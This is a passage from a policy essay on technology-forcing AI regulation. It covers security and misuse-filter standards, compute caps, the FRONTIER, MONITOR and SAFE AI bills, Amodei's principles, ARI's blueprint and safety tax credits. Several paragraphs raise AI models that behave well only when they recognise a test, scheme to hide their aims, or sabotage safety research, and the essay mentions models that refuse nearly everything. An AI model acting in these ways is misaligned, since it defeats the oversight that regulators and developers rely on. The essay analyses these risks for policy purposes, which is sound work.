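### Which safeguards suit forcing?

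Security is the best candidate for a technology-forcing rule because testers can observe whether they obtained the model's weights, specialist suppliers can earn money from better products, and users would hardly notice the change.

Filters against misuse are a second plausible candidate for such a rule. A regulator could measure how many hours a team of experts needs to extract dangerous instructions, using questions the developer hasn't seen. It would also need to limit how often the model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise a developer could pass with a model that refuses nearly everything, and users might turn against the rule as drivers turned against the ignition interlock. Such a rule doesn't work for models whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads one can remove the filters.

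There may be no usable measure of alignment. A model that recognised a test could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. Arbel cites studies finding that scores on safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a law that demanded higher scores might mostly produce more powerful models.

The evidence would also have to be very strong. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a developer could reduce the existential risk from a model to 0.25 percent. Even on very optimistic assumptions, the developer would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were not, which is enough to lower a risk of about 3 percent to 0.25 percent. The main worry is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A developer might be 80 percent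 sure that its model isn't scheming and have no way of becoming much surer. AI systems could do much of the research, but the developer would then have to know that they weren't sabotaging it.

A demanding standard might produce the missing science, because developers who could not proceed without strong evidence would fund research into how to get it. This is the basic case for technology forcing, and it could be right, but the EPA's record on toxic air pollutants, for which it long had no workable definition of "safe", is discouraging.

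Until a better measure exists, regulators could limit what goes into AI development instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that independent auditors verify how each company divides its computing power, and that companies limit the share used to improve capabilities to 15 percent. In their example, a company starts by using 64 percent for capability research and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. They estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by about a year. The cap isn't technology-forcing, because a company could obey it without making anything safer. It would provide more time, but Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough.

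### The bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Safety standard | Who tests | If a model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | The government can block it |
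| MONITOR Act | Approval of each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | No release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside each company | The commerce secretary can block release |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill called for risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three current bills. Under it, developers would know the government might stop a model, but they would have no required level of protection to work towards.

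Like car certification, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Whether the Act forced new technology would depend on what the regulator required. If the regulator approved any model with the best available safeguards, the Act would in effect set a best-available-technology rule.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the hypothetical security law. The government would set standards that models have to meet, and could base them on the danger. It could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

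Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Hashim calls 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. Some notice is useful for a technology-forcing standard, because engineers need time to build what the law requires. But if the regulator spent the 18 months deciding on its standards, developers would not know what to build until the period ended.

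Going by Hashim and colleagues' descriptions, none of the bills sets both a level and a date in the statute, the way the 1970 act did. Leaving the level to a regulator makes it easier to update but also easier to weaken. Enacting any bill will be hard. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now work with Democrats on AI safety (both in Stanton's report).

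### Amodei's principles and ARI's blueprint

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license examine every frontier model, and the government can block any that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
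3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. A company waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

"Unacceptable risk" is a harm-based test, but without a number, whoever decides each case sets the level of risk allowed. Lifland supports giving the government this power and expects its judgments to be contested however careful the process is. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That delay would help, but it wouldn't set a required level of protection.

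Congress could write the fifth principle as a technology-forcing rule. Lifland quotes Amodei as seeing promise in blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather limit the computing power used for AI research, which an auditor can check. Congress could do both, using the limit to gain time and the threshold to give developers a reason to improve their safeguards.

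Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even when they obey it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both. Liability can push organisations beyond a weak standard, as it did the hospitals that used ethylene oxide. But Mowshowitz also considers the best that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a law that made every company match the leader would still leave a great deal of risk.

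The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) addresses the choice between the two models more directly. ARI writes that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". A regulator would set minimum standards on a fixed cycle and could never accept a lower safety margin than before. When one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of every developer. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until that was settled, which would put pressure on the developer to prove its case. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court.

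This design permits technology forcing without requiring it. A cautious regulator could wait to tighten the standards until someone had already done better, which would discourage developers from looking for improvements. Publishing targets several years ahead would help, because developers and suppliers would know what they had to achieve, whether or not anyone had done it. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for a 2030 deadline.

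ARI and other groups also wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking that the government set binding standards rather than let companies write their own (ARI, 2026).

### Could rewards work better than mandates?

Arbel doubts that Congress has the appetite for mandates or that anyone knows what they should require. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI", Arbel writes, and proposes paying for the search:

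- A tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases.
- A credit for customers who use certified systems, perhaps 10 percent of what they spend.
- Preference in government purchasing for companies that lead on safety, and patents that let an inventor earn modest royalties while rivals use the invention.
- A presidential medal and a public ranking for solving recognised safety problems.

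Even a company with plenty of money may assign its next engineers to work other than safety, and the research credit could change that decision. Arbel notes that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured, but later left the team with 1 or 2 percent. Royalties would reward a company for sharing a better safeguard, which neither the car makers' royalty-free patent pool nor a feasibility limit did.

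But rewards also face the measurement problem. The tax authority would have to distinguish safety research from ordinary capability research, and a certifier would have to decide which models were safe. Arbel acknowledges the difficulty and proposes audits. Occasionally subsidising the wrong project also does less harm than licensing the wrong model.

Arbel's own example shows why rewards may need a mandate behind them. Volvo was looking for an advantage when it introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and it let its competitors use the invention, though no law required it to do either. Seat belts reached every new car through a federal requirement that took effect nine years later.

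The two approaches also reinforce each other. In the hypothetical choice between research and lobbying, a $0.5 billion credit towards the research would make research pay once the chance of enforcement reached about 43 percent, instead of 60 percent. A credit on its own would help developers already inclined to do the work, but a careless developer could turn it down, and it would take only one careless developer to cause a catastrophe.
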